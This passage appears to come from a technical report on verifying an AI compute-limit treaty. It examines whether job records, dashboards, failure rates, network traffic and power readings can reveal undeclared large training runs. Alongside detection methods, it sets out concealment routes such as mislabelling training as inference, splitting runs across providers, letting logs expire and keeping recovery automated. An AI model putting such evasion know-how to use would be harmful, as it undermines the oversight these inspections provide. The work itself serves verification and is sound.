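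A run of 10^26 FLOP could not fit in the remainder, because it would fill the whole cluster for nearly five months. Heim and colleagues assume a run of this size needs more chip time, 60,000 H100s for 90 days, which would take this cluster nine months. (At the chip's 16-bit peak, their assumptions give closer to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.) Ruling out a run of 10^22 FLOP would require a remainder below 0.05%, and operators' records are unlikely to be that exact.

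Accounting for all but 5% of chip time would already be good bookkeeping. Meta's two clusters averaged 83% and 85% utilization, which here seems to mean the share of chip time assigned to jobs. At the same rates, the 20,000 chips would lose 90,000 to 102,000 chip-days a month to downtime and idleness, enough for more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta's clusters had these gaps even though Kokolis and colleagues describe them as fully loaded, so a large gap is not by itself a sign of cheating.

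The operator therefore has to show that the supposedly unused chips were idle. Power readings can help, because an idle A100 at Acme drew about 60 watts against a rated maximum of 400. An inspector could also use Slurm's server lists and start times to check which chips were unused and when. A remainder of 30,000 chip-days is much more suspicious if it comes from the same 1,000 chips all month than if it comes from 20,000 chips each idle for a day and a half at different times, because such scattered gaps would be of little use for synchronous training.

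Small remainders also add up. If 5% of this cluster's chip time is left unexplained every month, the total after a year is 365,000 chip-days, enough for a run of more than 10^25 FLOP. An inspector who checked each month separately, without adding up the remainders, would miss it.

The calculation depends on the declared use being accurate. If the operator declared a training run as inference, the run would be counted in the 552,000 chip-days and leave no remainder. Exaggerated downtime would also hide a run, although hardware technicians would know that the machines weren't broken.

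### Rented machines, chained jobs and expired logs

A laboratory that rents machines often runs its own scheduler on them, so the cloud company has billing records but no job list. If the laboratory reserved the machines in advance, the bill is the same whether or not they were used, so it gives only an upper limit on how much training took place.

Heim and colleagues point to other records that the provider keeps. The provider meters the data that enters and leaves the cluster, which could help show whether machines elsewhere took part in a run. It also knows which machines can communicate with each other and so could have worked on one job. An inspector needs the laboratory's database to see the jobs themselves, but can compare its totals with the provider's bills. The laboratory would need the provider's cooperation to hide a block of machines from both sets of records.

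A long run also rarely appears as a single job. Meta's clusters limited each job to seven days, so the month-long run would have needed at least five jobs, even without restarts. At Acme, fewer than 5% of jobs lasted more than a day, which the laboratory's researchers attributed to frequent failures during pretraining. Because training runs are normally split into shorter jobs, an operator could disguise a run without doing anything that looked unusual.

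The jobs in such a chain are often easy to link. Each has the same user and about the same number of chips, and starts soon after the last one ended. The working directory and software image usually stay the same too, although the user can change both. Kokolis and colleagues grouped Meta's jobs into complete runs for their own study, so reconstructing runs is practical when nobody is trying to prevent it. If someone has disguised the links, an inspector can still add up all the chip time used by one user or account to get an upper limit on the chip time of any single run within that total.

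That limit fails if the laboratory splits the run among several providers. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers record how many operations per second a customer could perform, as well as the running total of operations. A customer that rents 10,000 chips from each of several providers for a few weeks would then stand out to each of them, because a cluster that large warrants an inquiry even if the rental is short.

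Slurm does not delete old job records by default, but they can still disappear. According to Debian's copy of an older Slurm manual, the database removes old jobs only if an administrator has set an age limit. Nielsen (2025), in *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the database job_script_table?*, told Slurm's support staff that his site never deletes job information and has records going back years. Amazon's managed version of Slurm also sets no age limit, but according to AWS's *defaultPurgeTimeInDays*, the records last only as long as the cluster exists. A customer who deletes a rented cluster after a run may therefore lose its job history without intending to hide anything.

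According to SchedMD's documentation, a site that deletes old records keeps an archive copy only if an administrator has turned archiving on. Stored job scripts take up a lot of space, and a support engineer replying to Nielsen's question noted that a site storing them might want a shorter deletion period than it would otherwise choose. Slurm deletes scripts and job records under the same setting, so a site that shortens the period to save space can lose its job records early too.

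Some evidence outlasts the job records. Slurm stores usage totals for each account under a separate retention setting, and finance departments keep invoices for years. Either would show, for example, that a project had used 30,000 chip-days in March, but not which servers it used or how many jobs it ran.

A treaty could set a minimum retention period, which would have to be longer than the runs it was meant to catch. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 100 days on 290 H100s, so a site that deleted records after 90 days would lose the records of the run's beginning before it finished. Sending regular copies to the verifier would also protect against later changes, because a database that the operator had altered would no longer match the copies.

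## What utilization dashboards and hardware failures reveal

An operator that alters its job database still has to keep the chips running. Its engineers do this using dashboards, which graph each server's condition, and alerts, which page them when something breaks. On a dashboard, a long training run looks different from a service that answers users, but it is much harder to distinguish from bulk inference. Breakdowns reveal more, because a fault in one chip can stop thousands of others training with it.

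### Chip readings and how often software takes them

In the workshop paper *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine standard readings from Nvidia chips once a second without measurably slowing the work. Their largest machines had eight chips, but the same readings are available on the chips in large clusters.

| Reading | What it measures |
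|---|---|
| Chip utilization | Share of the time in which the chip was running any program |
| Memory utilization | Share of the time in which the chip was reading or writing its memory |
| Memory in use | How much memory programs have reserved |
| Power draw | Watts used by the chip |
| Temperature | Heat of the chip |
| Processor clock and memory clock (two readings) | Working speed, which can fall if the chip gets too hot |
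| Data sent and data received (two readings) | Traffic between the chip and the rest of its server |

Chip utilization is easy to misread, because 100% means only that something was running on the chip. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) note in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that the usual software for pooling gradients occupies only 4 of an H100's 132 processing units, and keeps them busy while it waits for data. A chip waiting for another chip that has failed can therefore show full utilization. Power draw would usually be a better guide, since a chip uses less electricity when waiting than when computing.

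Operators take readings at different intervals. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company, which owns TikTok, checks its servers' operating systems every 2 seconds, its chips every 10 and its network every 30. Meta collects records of communication from every chip in a job every 5 to 20 seconds. But a month of one-second readings from 10,000 chips would be more than 200 billion numbers, so graphs covering days or weeks normally show averages.

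Averaging hides the cadence of training steps. In published models, a step takes about a second, but steps in real runs can take much longer. They took about 20 seconds in Meta's largest runs, and *MegaScale* (2024), an earlier ByteDance paper, reports 6.3 seconds in a test on 12,288 chips. A one-minute average covers between three and nine such steps and turns them into a nearly flat line. Readings taken every 10 seconds are also too far apart to follow a 6-second step. To see the cadence, an engineer would need a reason to look at recent, unaveraged readings.

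Some monitoring tools show anyone with access that a job is training a model. ByteDance's system tracks the loss (the measure of how wrong the model's predictions are) and treats a fivefold jump as a sign of a fault. Another of its tools draws a heat map of how long each chip takes to run the forward and backward passes, which engineers used to find the 0.5% of machines that were slowing down the rest. An operator could restrict these tools to a few people and leave everyone else with the nine basic readings.

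### Training, serving and bulk inference on the screen

A long training run keeps its chips busy day and night. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that throughput in Meta's run for its largest Llama 3 model varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day, because midday heat slowed the chips slightly. A service for users tends to be busiest when its users are awake. Its traffic also comes from outside the cluster, whereas a training job gets nearly all its data from the company's own storage. Rahman and Tajdari built software that classifies workloads from chip readings, but an engineer glancing at a dashboard can judge only by the shape of the graphs.

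Checkpoints make training visible to whoever runs the storage system. In the Llama 3 run, each chip saved between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes at every checkpoint, so 16,384 chips would have written at most about 65 terabytes. Meta's storage could accept 7 terabytes a second at its peak, and even at that rate a checkpoint of that size would have taken at least nine seconds to write. The Llama 3 paper describes bursts that briefly saturated the storage network. Kokolis and colleagues found that larger jobs on Meta's research clusters typically saved a checkpoint every hour. Salpekar and colleagues describe saving one every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes.

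Even engineers who cannot see the traffic between chips may see these bursts. On Meta's research clusters, storage traffic and gradients travel over separate networks, so the checkpoints would show up on the switches that also carry ordinary traffic such as logins and scheduling messages.

Newer methods of saving checkpoints make the bursts less obvious. The system in *MegaScale* copies the weights into each server's main memory within seconds and then moves them to shared storage in the background, which spreads out the traffic. By 2025, ByteDance could save a checkpoint at every step in the memory and local disks of the training servers, so it could recover from a fault without shared storage. An operator would probably still put some copies in shared storage, but a cluster that shows no regular bursts may still be training.

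Bulk inference removes several of the other contrasts. A company might use it to summarize millions of documents or generate text for training a later model. The work comes from a queue, so the chips can run at a steady load all night with no users connected. The company can also run these jobs on its serving chips when demand is low, which would even out the usual daily rise and fall in load.

| Sign | Long training run | Service for users | Bulk inference |
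|---|---|---|---|
| Load over a day | Nearly flat | Rises and falls with demand | Nearly flat while the queue is full |
| Traffic from users | Little or none | Constant | Little or none |
| Memory in use | High and steady | Often high and steady | Often high and steady |
| Writing to storage | Often large bursts every 30 to 60 minutes | Small | Small, if it saves only text |
| Effect of one failed chip | Usually stops the whole job | Stops one copy of the model | Stops one copy of the model |

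Memory in use is a poor guide in all three cases, because serving software often reserves most of a chip's memory when it starts. Storage is a better guide. If 10,000 chips each generated 2,000 tokens a second, at four bytes a token, they would together write 80 megabytes a second and take more than nine days to fill as much space as one 65-terabyte checkpoint. Chip failures show the difference most reliably. When a chip fails during serving, it may interrupt a copy of a large model that runs on dozens of chips, but the other copies keep running.

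### How often large runs break down

One failed chip normally sends a whole synchronous job back to its last checkpoint. On a dashboard, the power draw of thousands of chips would fall together and recover minutes later. Wan and colleagues observed that restarting a job on about 10,000 chips often took more than ten minutes before they improved the process. An interruption that long would show up even on a graph of five-minute averages.

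The published interruption counts all come from the companies that did the training, which define an interruption slightly differently. The counts for ByteDance's 2025 runs, for example, include times when its engineers stopped training to change the code.

| Training run | Chips | Duration | Interruptions | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024 paper) | Up to 16,384 H100s | 54 days | 466, of which 419 unexpected | 2.8 hours |
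| ByteDance, *MegaScale* (2024 paper) | Over 10,000 | Several weeks | Over 100 | Not stated |
| ByteDance, model of over 70 billion parameters (2025 paper) | 9,600 | About 3 months | 175 | 12 hours |
| ByteDance, model of over 200 billion parameters (2025 paper) | 9,600 | About 1 month | 125 | 6 hours |
| Meta, recurring job (2026 preprint) | About 32,000 | Not stated | 678 unexpected | 2.6 hours |

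Hardware causes most of the interruptions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* puts its share at about 78% and attributes 58.7% to the AI chips, although the counts in the same paper add up to 64%. Network switches and cables caused 8.4%, and software bugs 12.9%. In Meta's 2026 figures, the chips' memory was the most common cause, at 22.9%. *MegaScale* reports problems including network connections that went down for a few seconds and servers that took 10% longer than the others to do the same calculation.

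Some faults slow a job without stopping it. *TrainMover* (2024) also counts those that persist until an operator intervenes, and cites a finding that interference from background tasks and network problems slowed training by about 35% on average. A slow job on thousands of chips is expensive, so somebody is likely to investigate.

The time between failures shrinks as a job grows. If each server fails *r* times a day on average, and failures are independent, then *N* servers have *N × r* failures a day. The expected time between them is therefore:

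time between failures = 1 ÷ (N × r)

Meta's larger research cluster has 6.5 failures per thousand server-days, so its *r* is 0.0065. A job on 16,384 chips uses 2,048 servers, which gives 13.3 failures a day, or one every 1.8 hours. Doubling the number of chips halves the time between failures.

The formula gives only a rough forecast because the failure rate changes. On that cluster, it ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per thousand server-days within a year, partly because of a faulty driver and a few bad network links. It also appeared to rise whenever engineers added a new health check, because they could then see faults they had been missing. Meta's 32,000-chip job had only 2.3 interruptions per thousand server-days. At that rate, a 100,000-chip job would fail about every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes at that size.

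Small runs break down much less often. At 2.3 to 6.5 failures per thousand server-days, a job on 384 chips should fail about once or twice a week. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports that same rate for BLOOM, an open model trained on 384 chips. But it reports over 40 interruptions in two weeks for OPT, an early Meta model trained on 992 chips, compared with the 4 to 11 expected at the same rates.

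The total number of failures in a run depends on its server-days, so it rises with the run's FLOP. Using 300 chips for a year or 3,000 for five weeks should produce about the same number of failures. An operator who uses fewer chips for longer therefore makes failures less frequent but should still have about as many in total.

Permitted work also breaks chips, so many failed parts are only weak evidence of training, though training may break somewhat more. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a preprint, reports that intensive training can expose weak parts that passed the factory's tests. Kokolis and colleagues found that technicians replaced chips about three times as often on the cluster that trained language models as on its sister cluster, and suggest heavier work as a possible reason. A repair technician would need to compare many months of records to notice such a difference, whereas an engineer watching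 a training job can see all its chips stop at once.

### How much recovery is automatic

Most interruptions to large training runs no longer need an engineer's attention, which makes an undeclared run easier to hide. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times during the 54 days of the Llama 3 run, and software handled the other interruptions. The system described in *MegaScale* found and fixed over 90% of faults automatically. On average, it took less than ten minutes to detect a failure and run its tests, and the job then made up the lost work within 15 minutes.

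ByteDance's 2025 system goes further: when a check finds a faulty server, the software swaps in a spare that has already passed its own tests and restarts the training. If it can't isolate the fault to one server in a group, it removes the whole group, including the healthy servers. Recovery from CUDA errors, a common type reported by Nvidia's software, took 93 seconds on average. If a recent change to the training code seems to have caused the problem, the software restores the previous version.

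Wan and colleagues break down the 300 incidents in the two runs on 9,600 chips. The software removed servers in 223 cases and reverted to older code in 26. The other 51 were changes the engineers wanted to make. In a hidden run, those engineers would already know about the training, so their restarts would not involve anyone new.

The faults that still need people are often the hardest to diagnose. In silent data corruption, a chip calculates a wrong result without reporting an error, and the mistake can spread to every other chip when they pool their gradients. *LLM-PRISM* cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two during Gemini training. In Meta's 32,000-chip job, silent data corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers after investigations that lasted from several hours to several days. ByteDance needed more than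 eight hours of stress tests to find the source of one such error, and its standard diagnostic tool catches only about 70% of these errors.

These investigations can also show engineers what a job is. In one case at Meta, 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. The engineers worked out which server held that part of the model and tested it. Doing this requires knowing that the cluster is training a model and roughly how big the model is, so an operator could not give the task to someone who believed the chips were answering customers' questions.

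The table gives estimates of how many interruptions would need human intervention in runs of different sizes. The estimates assume H100s at 40% utilization and 2.3 to 6.5 interruptions per thousand server-days. In the last column, the lower figure uses the share of interruptions that needed significant manual work in the Llama 3 run (under 1%). The upper figure assumes that software fails to fix 10% of interruptions, which is consistent with *MegaScale*.

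| Run size (FLOP) | Server-days | Expected interruptions | Interruptions that need people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 36 | Probably none | Probably none |
| 10^24 | 3,600 | 8 to 23 | 0 to 2 |
| 10^25 | 36,000 | 80 to 230 | 1 to 23 |
| 10^26 | 360,000 | 800 to 2,300 | 6 to 230 |

A well-equipped laboratory could thus finish a run at the draft agreement's general limit of 10^24 FLOP without any engineer having to check a dashboard. A technician might still have to replace broken parts, but would probably not learn which job had been using them.

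Smaller operators may rely more on people to restart interrupted runs. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes models whose developers had to resubmit the job by hand after every interruption, although it notes that Slurm can be set up to do much of this automatically. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 65-billion-parameter model trained on 480 chips, with hardware trouble almost every week. The team kept four spare servers, swapped one in after each failure and restarted the job. At a site run like this, a person might restart a run of 10^24 FLOP between 8 and 23 times, and would see the program's name each time.

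Even the sudden drop in load may become harder to see. Salpekar and colleagues tested a method on 98,000 chips that divides them into groups, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group goes offline to recover, and the others soon continue. This cut the pause for the whole job from ten minutes to three and raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. Meta uses 10 to 20 groups, so after the short pause a dashboard would show perhaps 5% to 10% of the chips still down. The method is meant for clusters of more than about 32,000 chips, where stopping every chip after a failure wastes too much computing time.

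None of these companies says how many people were on call. The number who learn about a run depends on how the engineers share the work as well as on how often the software fails. If eight engineers took week-long turns, all eight would be on call at least once in 100 days. Most of them would probably have to deal with the job if there were 23 calls, but only one would if there were a single call. Using a separate group of trusted engineers would limit how many people learned about the run, but the regular team might wonder why it never got an alert from the chips the job was using.

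## What the network between chips reveals

An operator can keep a run's alerts away from the regular on-call team, but most large runs don't fit inside one machine or rack, so their chips exchange data through switches that the site's network engineers install and monitor. These engineers may notice something unusual in what managers ask them to build, and later in the traffic.

### What engineers build for a large run

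*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network Meta designed to train Llama 4 and similar models. Switches join the chips in a rack, the racks in a zone, the zones in a building and finally the buildings. A message to another rack in the same zone takes 7 times as long as one within a rack, a message to another zone takes 15 times as long, and a message to another building takes 30 times as long. Capacity also falls with distance. In Meta's Llama 3 network, the links out of a zone could carry only about 14% of what the chips inside could send. Meta raised this to about 36% so that it could train on more chips at once. Such an upgrade takes many extra switches and cables, so the network team would know about it well before any training started.

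Someone must then decide which machines work together. Salpekar and colleagues keep all the chips that hold one copy of the model in the same zone or building and put other copies elsewhere, because communication between copies tolerates delay better than communication within a copy. Grouping machines this way is harder in shared clusters. *MonkeyTree* (2026), a preprint, cites a finding from Alibaba that congestion slowed up to 36.1% of jobs, and proposes moving jobs between machines to clear the busy links. Engineers told to move everyone else's work off a block of neighboring racks would reasonably conclude that a large job was about to run across them.

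Engineers also adjust how the network handles congestion. Many AI clusters use RoCE, which moves data over Ethernet directly between the memories of different machines. RoCE works badly if data arrives far out of order. In synchronous training, one late transfer also holds up every chip. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes transfers that take about 100 microseconds, so even a brief imbalance between paths matters. A request to tune the network for thousands of machines that all send at once would point toward training.

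The network's layout can also be informative. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a cluster that, like Meta's research clusters, carries checkpoints and traffic between chips on separate networks. Its designers arranged the network between chips around the communication patterns of training, which required fewer switches but gave traffic fewer alternative routes.

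These signs are most useful at a site built to serve users. Serving also needs fast links. llm-d's *Wide Expert Parallelism*, a setup guide for serving software, describes spreading one model over 32 chips joined by RoCE or InfiniBand (a specialized network for supercomputers). But separate copies of a served model don't need to combine their results, so an operator has little reason to ask for equally fast links among thousands of chips.

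At a site already equipped for training, a forbidden run might need no new cables or settings. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer that used the same design, 72-chip racks joined by RoCE, for training and for its main inference capacity. About 130 B200s, which would fit in two such racks, can reach the draft agreement's general limit of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. A single rack would take about six months, and it would not have to send any gradients through the switches between racks.

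### How chips exchange gradients

When several groups of chips each train a copy of the model, they have to average their gradients before every weight update. A common way to do this is a ring all-reduce, in which each group sends data only to the next group in a circle.

With four groups, the exchange works as follows:

1. Each group divides its gradients into four equal chunks.
2. Each group sends one chunk to its neighbor, which adds its own values for the same chunk and passes on the sum. After three rounds, every group holds the complete sum for one chunk.
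3. The groups pass the completed chunks around the circle for another three rounds, until everyone has all four.
4. Each group divides the sums by four and updates its weights.

Each group has sent six chunks, or one and a half times the size of its gradients. For *N* groups and gradients of size *G*, the amount is:

data sent per group per step = 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × G

Each group also receives the same amount. As *N* grows, this amount approaches 2*G*. *G* is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per gradient (usually two), so each group's traffic depends on the size of the model and hardly on the number of groups.

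Scher and Thiergart use a lower figure to avoid overstating the traffic. They assume that a central server does the averaging, so each group sends its gradients once and receives the average once per step. They apply this to the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters and which Meta trained mostly in groups of 128 H100s. Its gradients take up about 810 GB and a step took about 6.2 seconds, so each group would have to transfer 131 GB a second in each direction. A group that only answered users would receive about 85 kB of text a second, about 1.5 million times less.

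Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, make a similar estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its gradients total 1.34 TB. Sending and receiving that much in a 10-second step takes about 2.7 × 10^11 bytes a second, which they round to 10^11. For inference, they assume a unit of 72 chips that each process 10,000 tokens a second, at two bytes per token. That is 1.4 million bytes a second, or roughly 10^6. By these estimates, training needs about 100,000 times as much outside communication as inference.

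Both estimates count only the traffic that enters or leaves a group of chips, not the traffic between chips within the group.

### A test on two machines

Sarbakysh and Moskvin compared training with inference on two rented machines with two A100s each, joined by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. Their monitoring software took a sample every 15 seconds, and they graphed five-minute averages. In the main comparison, the machines exchanged about 1 GB a second during training and about 10 kB a second during inference. Other training runs, on a standard model and a mixture-of-experts model, reached 2 to 3 GB a second.

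Averaging obscures less in network traffic than on a utilization dashboard. It flattened the bursts of gradient traffic into a line, but the line stayed high because the average included all the bytes sent. The researchers found a running total more reliable than momentary speed, since short bursts can fall between two samples. They proposed a limit of 1 MB a second and an alert when a machine sends more than 2 GB in an hour.

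Other kinds of inference came closer to the limit. Generating images produced peaks of about 700 kB a second, and a machine that sustained that rate for an hour would send 2.5 GB and set off the alert. Generating video produced less traffic because each clip took so long to compute. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit every time, but it happened only once per session and the data moved in one direction.

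The researchers also tried low-communication training, in which machines work separately and combine their results only occasionally. This cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The remaining traffic came in bursts of 150 to 200 MB a second, which was still far above the inference traffic and triggered the alert. Scher and Thiergart guess that such methods might eventually cut gradient traffic by a factor of 10,000. In their Llama example, that would leave 13 MB a second, still about 150 times the inference figure. They also cite a test on a 1.1-billion-parameter model in which reduced communication made the results slightly worse.

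This is an unreviewed report on four chips, and Aaron Scher, who helped write the draft agreement, supervised the project. Sarbakysh and Moskvin are fairly confident of their conclusions but less so of the details, and they list many weaknesses:

- The operator runs the monitoring software on its own machines and could easily falsify the readings.
- The software watched only the main network card and the connections inside each machine, so it would miss other channels.
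- Reinforcement learning, and methods that train only a small part of a model's weights, may need much less communication than ordinary training. The researchers tested neither.
- Better low-communication methods might eventually stay under the limit.
- A run that fits inside one unit would not cross the monitored links at all.
- Companies use many chips for experiments, which may look like neither normal training nor normal serving.
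- The models were small, and commercial services often spread one model across dozens of chips in many machines.

The last weakness matters most for network engineers at a large site. The text-inference test ran the whole model on one machine, so almost nothing except questions and answers had to cross the link. The result, near 10 kB a second, is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show how much traffic a service running on a hundred machines would produce.

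### Serving systems that use many machines

DeepSeek's models are mixtures of experts. Most of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. If the experts are on different machines, the intermediate values for every token must travel to the chosen experts and back at each of these layers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper on the model's hardware, gives the time this takes for a chip handling 32 tokens:

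(1 + 2) bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 values ÷ 50 GB/s = 121 microseconds

Each value takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back. The chip moves about 6 MB per layer for a batch of about 32 tokens, so each generated token accounts for roughly 11.5 MB of traffic over the model's 61 layers. The token itself needs only two bytes. In the paper's idealized calculation, a 400-gigabit network card, which carries 50 GB a second, limits the service to 67 tokens a second for each user.

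Other developers have built such systems. The SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test in which nine machines, with 72 H100s in total, ran one copy of the model. Each machine generated about 22,300 tokens a second. The team did not publish traffic figures, but at 11.5 MB per token, excluding data sent to experts on the same machine, the formula gives an estimate of about 2 TB a second between the nine machines. That is about 15 times the 134 GB a second of gradients that a 72-chip unit would send while training the same model.

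A counter on each machine's network port could therefore show more traffic from serving the model than the gradient estimate predicts for training. Training the model across the same machines would also create expert traffic, and the gradients might add less than a tenth to it. To see the gradients separately, an engineer would have to measure the traffic leaving the whole 72-chip group.

Newer hardware makes that easier. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, eight-chip machines send some of the expert traffic over the InfiniBand network, while a 72-chip rack carries all of it over its own NVLink connections. The switches between 72-chip racks would therefore carry little expert traffic, and the contrast that Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe would return.

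However, serving systems also send cached data between machines. A model stores intermediate values in a cache while it reads a prompt (prefill), then uses that cache to generate each token of the answer (decode). Large services often run the two stages on separate machines, because prefill needs fast arithmetic and decode needs fast memory, so the cache must cross the network. *Lynx* (2026) gives an example of a 23.5 GB cache that takes about two seconds to send over a 100-gigabit link. All the low-communication training traffic in the two-machine test would equal about four of these transfers.

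*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a preprint from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measured how quickly different models produce this data. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, eight H200s running MiniMax-M2.5 produced about 60 gigabits, or 7.5 GB, of cache a second. The researchers calculate 3.8 terabits a second for 512 chips. That is 0.9 GB a second per chip, compared with 1.0 GB for the gradients in the Llama example, so an engineer could not tell the two cases apart from the amount of data alone.

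The cache is much smaller in hybrid models, in which most layers store a fixed or limited amount of data regardless of prompt length. Ring-2.5-1T, a trillion-parameter model, would need about 170 gigabits a second for the same 512 chips. In a modeled case study, 32 chips running one of Moonshot's hybrid models sent 13 gigabits, or 1.6 GB, a second to another cluster. That is still about 1,600 times the limit of 1 MB a second.

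AI agents can increase the traffic because they exchange many messages with a model in one session. Some services resend the full cache at every turn, according to *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026). Keeping a session on the same decode machine avoids most of these transfers, but in the paper's simulation the cache was still missing from that machine's memory on 7.6% of turns.

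The table converts these figures to averages per chip, in one direction. Apart from the MiniMax measurement, they are calculations.

| Data | Where an engineer would measure it | Traffic per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, 405 billion parameters (Scher and Thiergart) | Between 128-chip groups | 1.0 GB/s |
| Gradients, 671 billion parameters (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | Between 72-chip units | 1.9 GB/s |
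| Text only, same model in use | Between 72-chip units | 20 kB/s |
| Expert traffic, same model design in use | Between eight-chip machines | About 30 GB/s |
| Cache, MiniMax-M2.5 | Leaving the prefill machines | 0.9 GB/s |
| Cache, Ring-2.5-1T | Leaving the prefill machines | 40 MB/s |

This also weakens requests for more network capacity as evidence. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) calculates that the links data centers already have can carry cache traffic, so a serving operator may never need to ask for more. An operator with fast links could also say they are for serving. The draft agreement counts machines as a networked cluster if more than 25 gigabits a second can pass between them, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). A single machine running prefill for MiniMax-M2.5 can send data faster than that.

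### Weight transfers in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning produces both kinds of traffic. *WeightBridge* (2026) explains that the chips that update the weights must stay synchronized, while those that generate attempts can work independently. After an update, the first group sends the new weights to the second.

Most of the chips in a training run may be running inference. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a run that used about 10,500 chips for four weeks, with 3.9 to 5.4 inference chips for every training chip. About 80% to 84% of the chips would have looked much like a serving system, and only 1,600 to 2,100 would have exchanged gradients.

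New weights arrive often and in large amounts. The system in *FlashNext-RL* (2026) sends about 260 GB to six copies of the model after every training step. Generation stops for the 15 to 18 seconds this takes, although the network would need less than a second to deliver the data to one machine. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports sending a trillion-parameter model from 256 training chips to 128 inference chips in 1.3 seconds. A monitor that samples every 15 seconds could miss how traffic rises and falls during such a burst, but the running total of data received at each receiving chip's port would still jump by several gigabytes.

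Repetition makes these transfers suspicious. Operators of a normal service load weights when they start a new copy, replace a failed one or release a new version. They have no obvious reason to replace all the weights after every batch of work using data from another group of chips instead of from storage. An engineer who saw one group send the same amount of data to another dozens of times a day would have good reason to suspect reinforcement learning, even if both groups were labeled as inference in the records.

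The generating chips can be in a different data center from the training chips, as in a case study in *TensorHub* (2026). Staff at the generating site would see only incoming weights and ordinary generation. They could notice how often the weights arrived, but they would have no gradient traffic to confirm what the other site was doing.

### What counters and flow records can separate

An ordinary port counter totals the bytes sent and received. These totals can distinguish training from inference if the training run needs more than one machine or rack, each served model fits inside one, and the service handles mostly text. They are much less useful when inference also sends expert or cache traffic over the same links.

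Comparing how much traffic machines send and receive helps distinguish training from inference in some cases. Machines grouped in a ring send and receive equal amounts, while prefill machines mostly send cache data and decode machines mostly receive it. Expert traffic during inference is roughly balanced, so it would still resemble training.

Flow records contain more detail than counters. They list which machines exchanged data, when each transfer began, how large it was and how long it took. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, uses these records on a platform where tenants rent machines for training. Its aim is to let the provider's engineers find slow jobs without seeing the tenants' code or settings.

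The software first groups chips that communicate with one another, then merges groups that use the same set of machines. Next, it checks the sizes of the transfers between each pair of chips. Transfers of intermediate values from one stage of a model to the next are all one size, while gradient exchanges produce several sizes. Finally, it uses the gaps between gradient exchanges to work out when each training step ended.

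From one minute of records, the software found 19 training jobs on 2,880 chips, and the internal teams running the jobs confirmed the result. On five jobs of 1,024 chips, it correctly identified the type of every communicating pair. Its reconstructed timing for one job was within 0.3% of the job's own logs. A cloud company's network engineers, who normally see no job names, could therefore learn how many chips a customer's job used and how long each step took.

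Jiang and colleagues knew the platform was for training, so they did not have to distinguish training from serving. On a mixed cluster, the first stage would also group together chips that served the same model, and a service that sent caches between many machines could look like one very large job. The engineer would then have to examine the timing of the traffic. Gradient exchanges should recur across the whole group at the end of every step, between the same chips each time, while cache transfers should follow users' requests and connect different machines as the load shifts.

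Expert traffic in bulk inference would be the hardest to tell from training, because it can run steadily among the same chips for days. The size of the exchanges might help, since Si and colleagues describe inference exchanges of a few megabytes each and much larger volumes for gradients. The name of the communication software would not help, because Meta uses the same library for training and inference. The number of chips that communicate could help more than size. The SGLang Team's decode group had 72 chips and DeepSeek's own had twice as many, so inference could explain a steady exchange among 144 chips, but it would be a poor explanation for 4,000 chips that all exchanged data at the same regular intervals.

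## What power and cooling measurements reveal

Gradient exchanges also show up in power measurements, because chips draw much less power while they wait for data than while they compute. Power engineers see less detail than network engineers, because their meters record only how many watts a rack, row or building draws.

With a fast power meter, an inspector can probably tell whether a large run is training from how the power rises and falls from moment to moment. An inspector might also hope to use the total energy to work out how much computing the chips did, but no power meter is enough for that by itself.

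### The rhythm of a training run

In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia present power readings from racks of H100s during a large production run. They explain that a chip draws close to its rated maximum power while it computes, and that its draw can fall close to idle while it communicates or saves a checkpoint.

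Estimates of the drop vary. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new kind of rack power supply, gives a drop of 80% within milliseconds for an H100. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, use an average drop of 30% in their model of training power. Developers try to overlap communication with computing, which makes the drop shallower, so its size probably differs from run to run.

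The drop matters at the scale of a building because it happens on all the chips together. If 10,000 chips each cut their draw by 300 watts at the same moment, the total falls by 3 megawatts. If they rose and fell independently, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total would typically vary by only 30 kilowatts:

synchronized swing = N × swing of one chip

independent swing ≈ √N × swing of one chip

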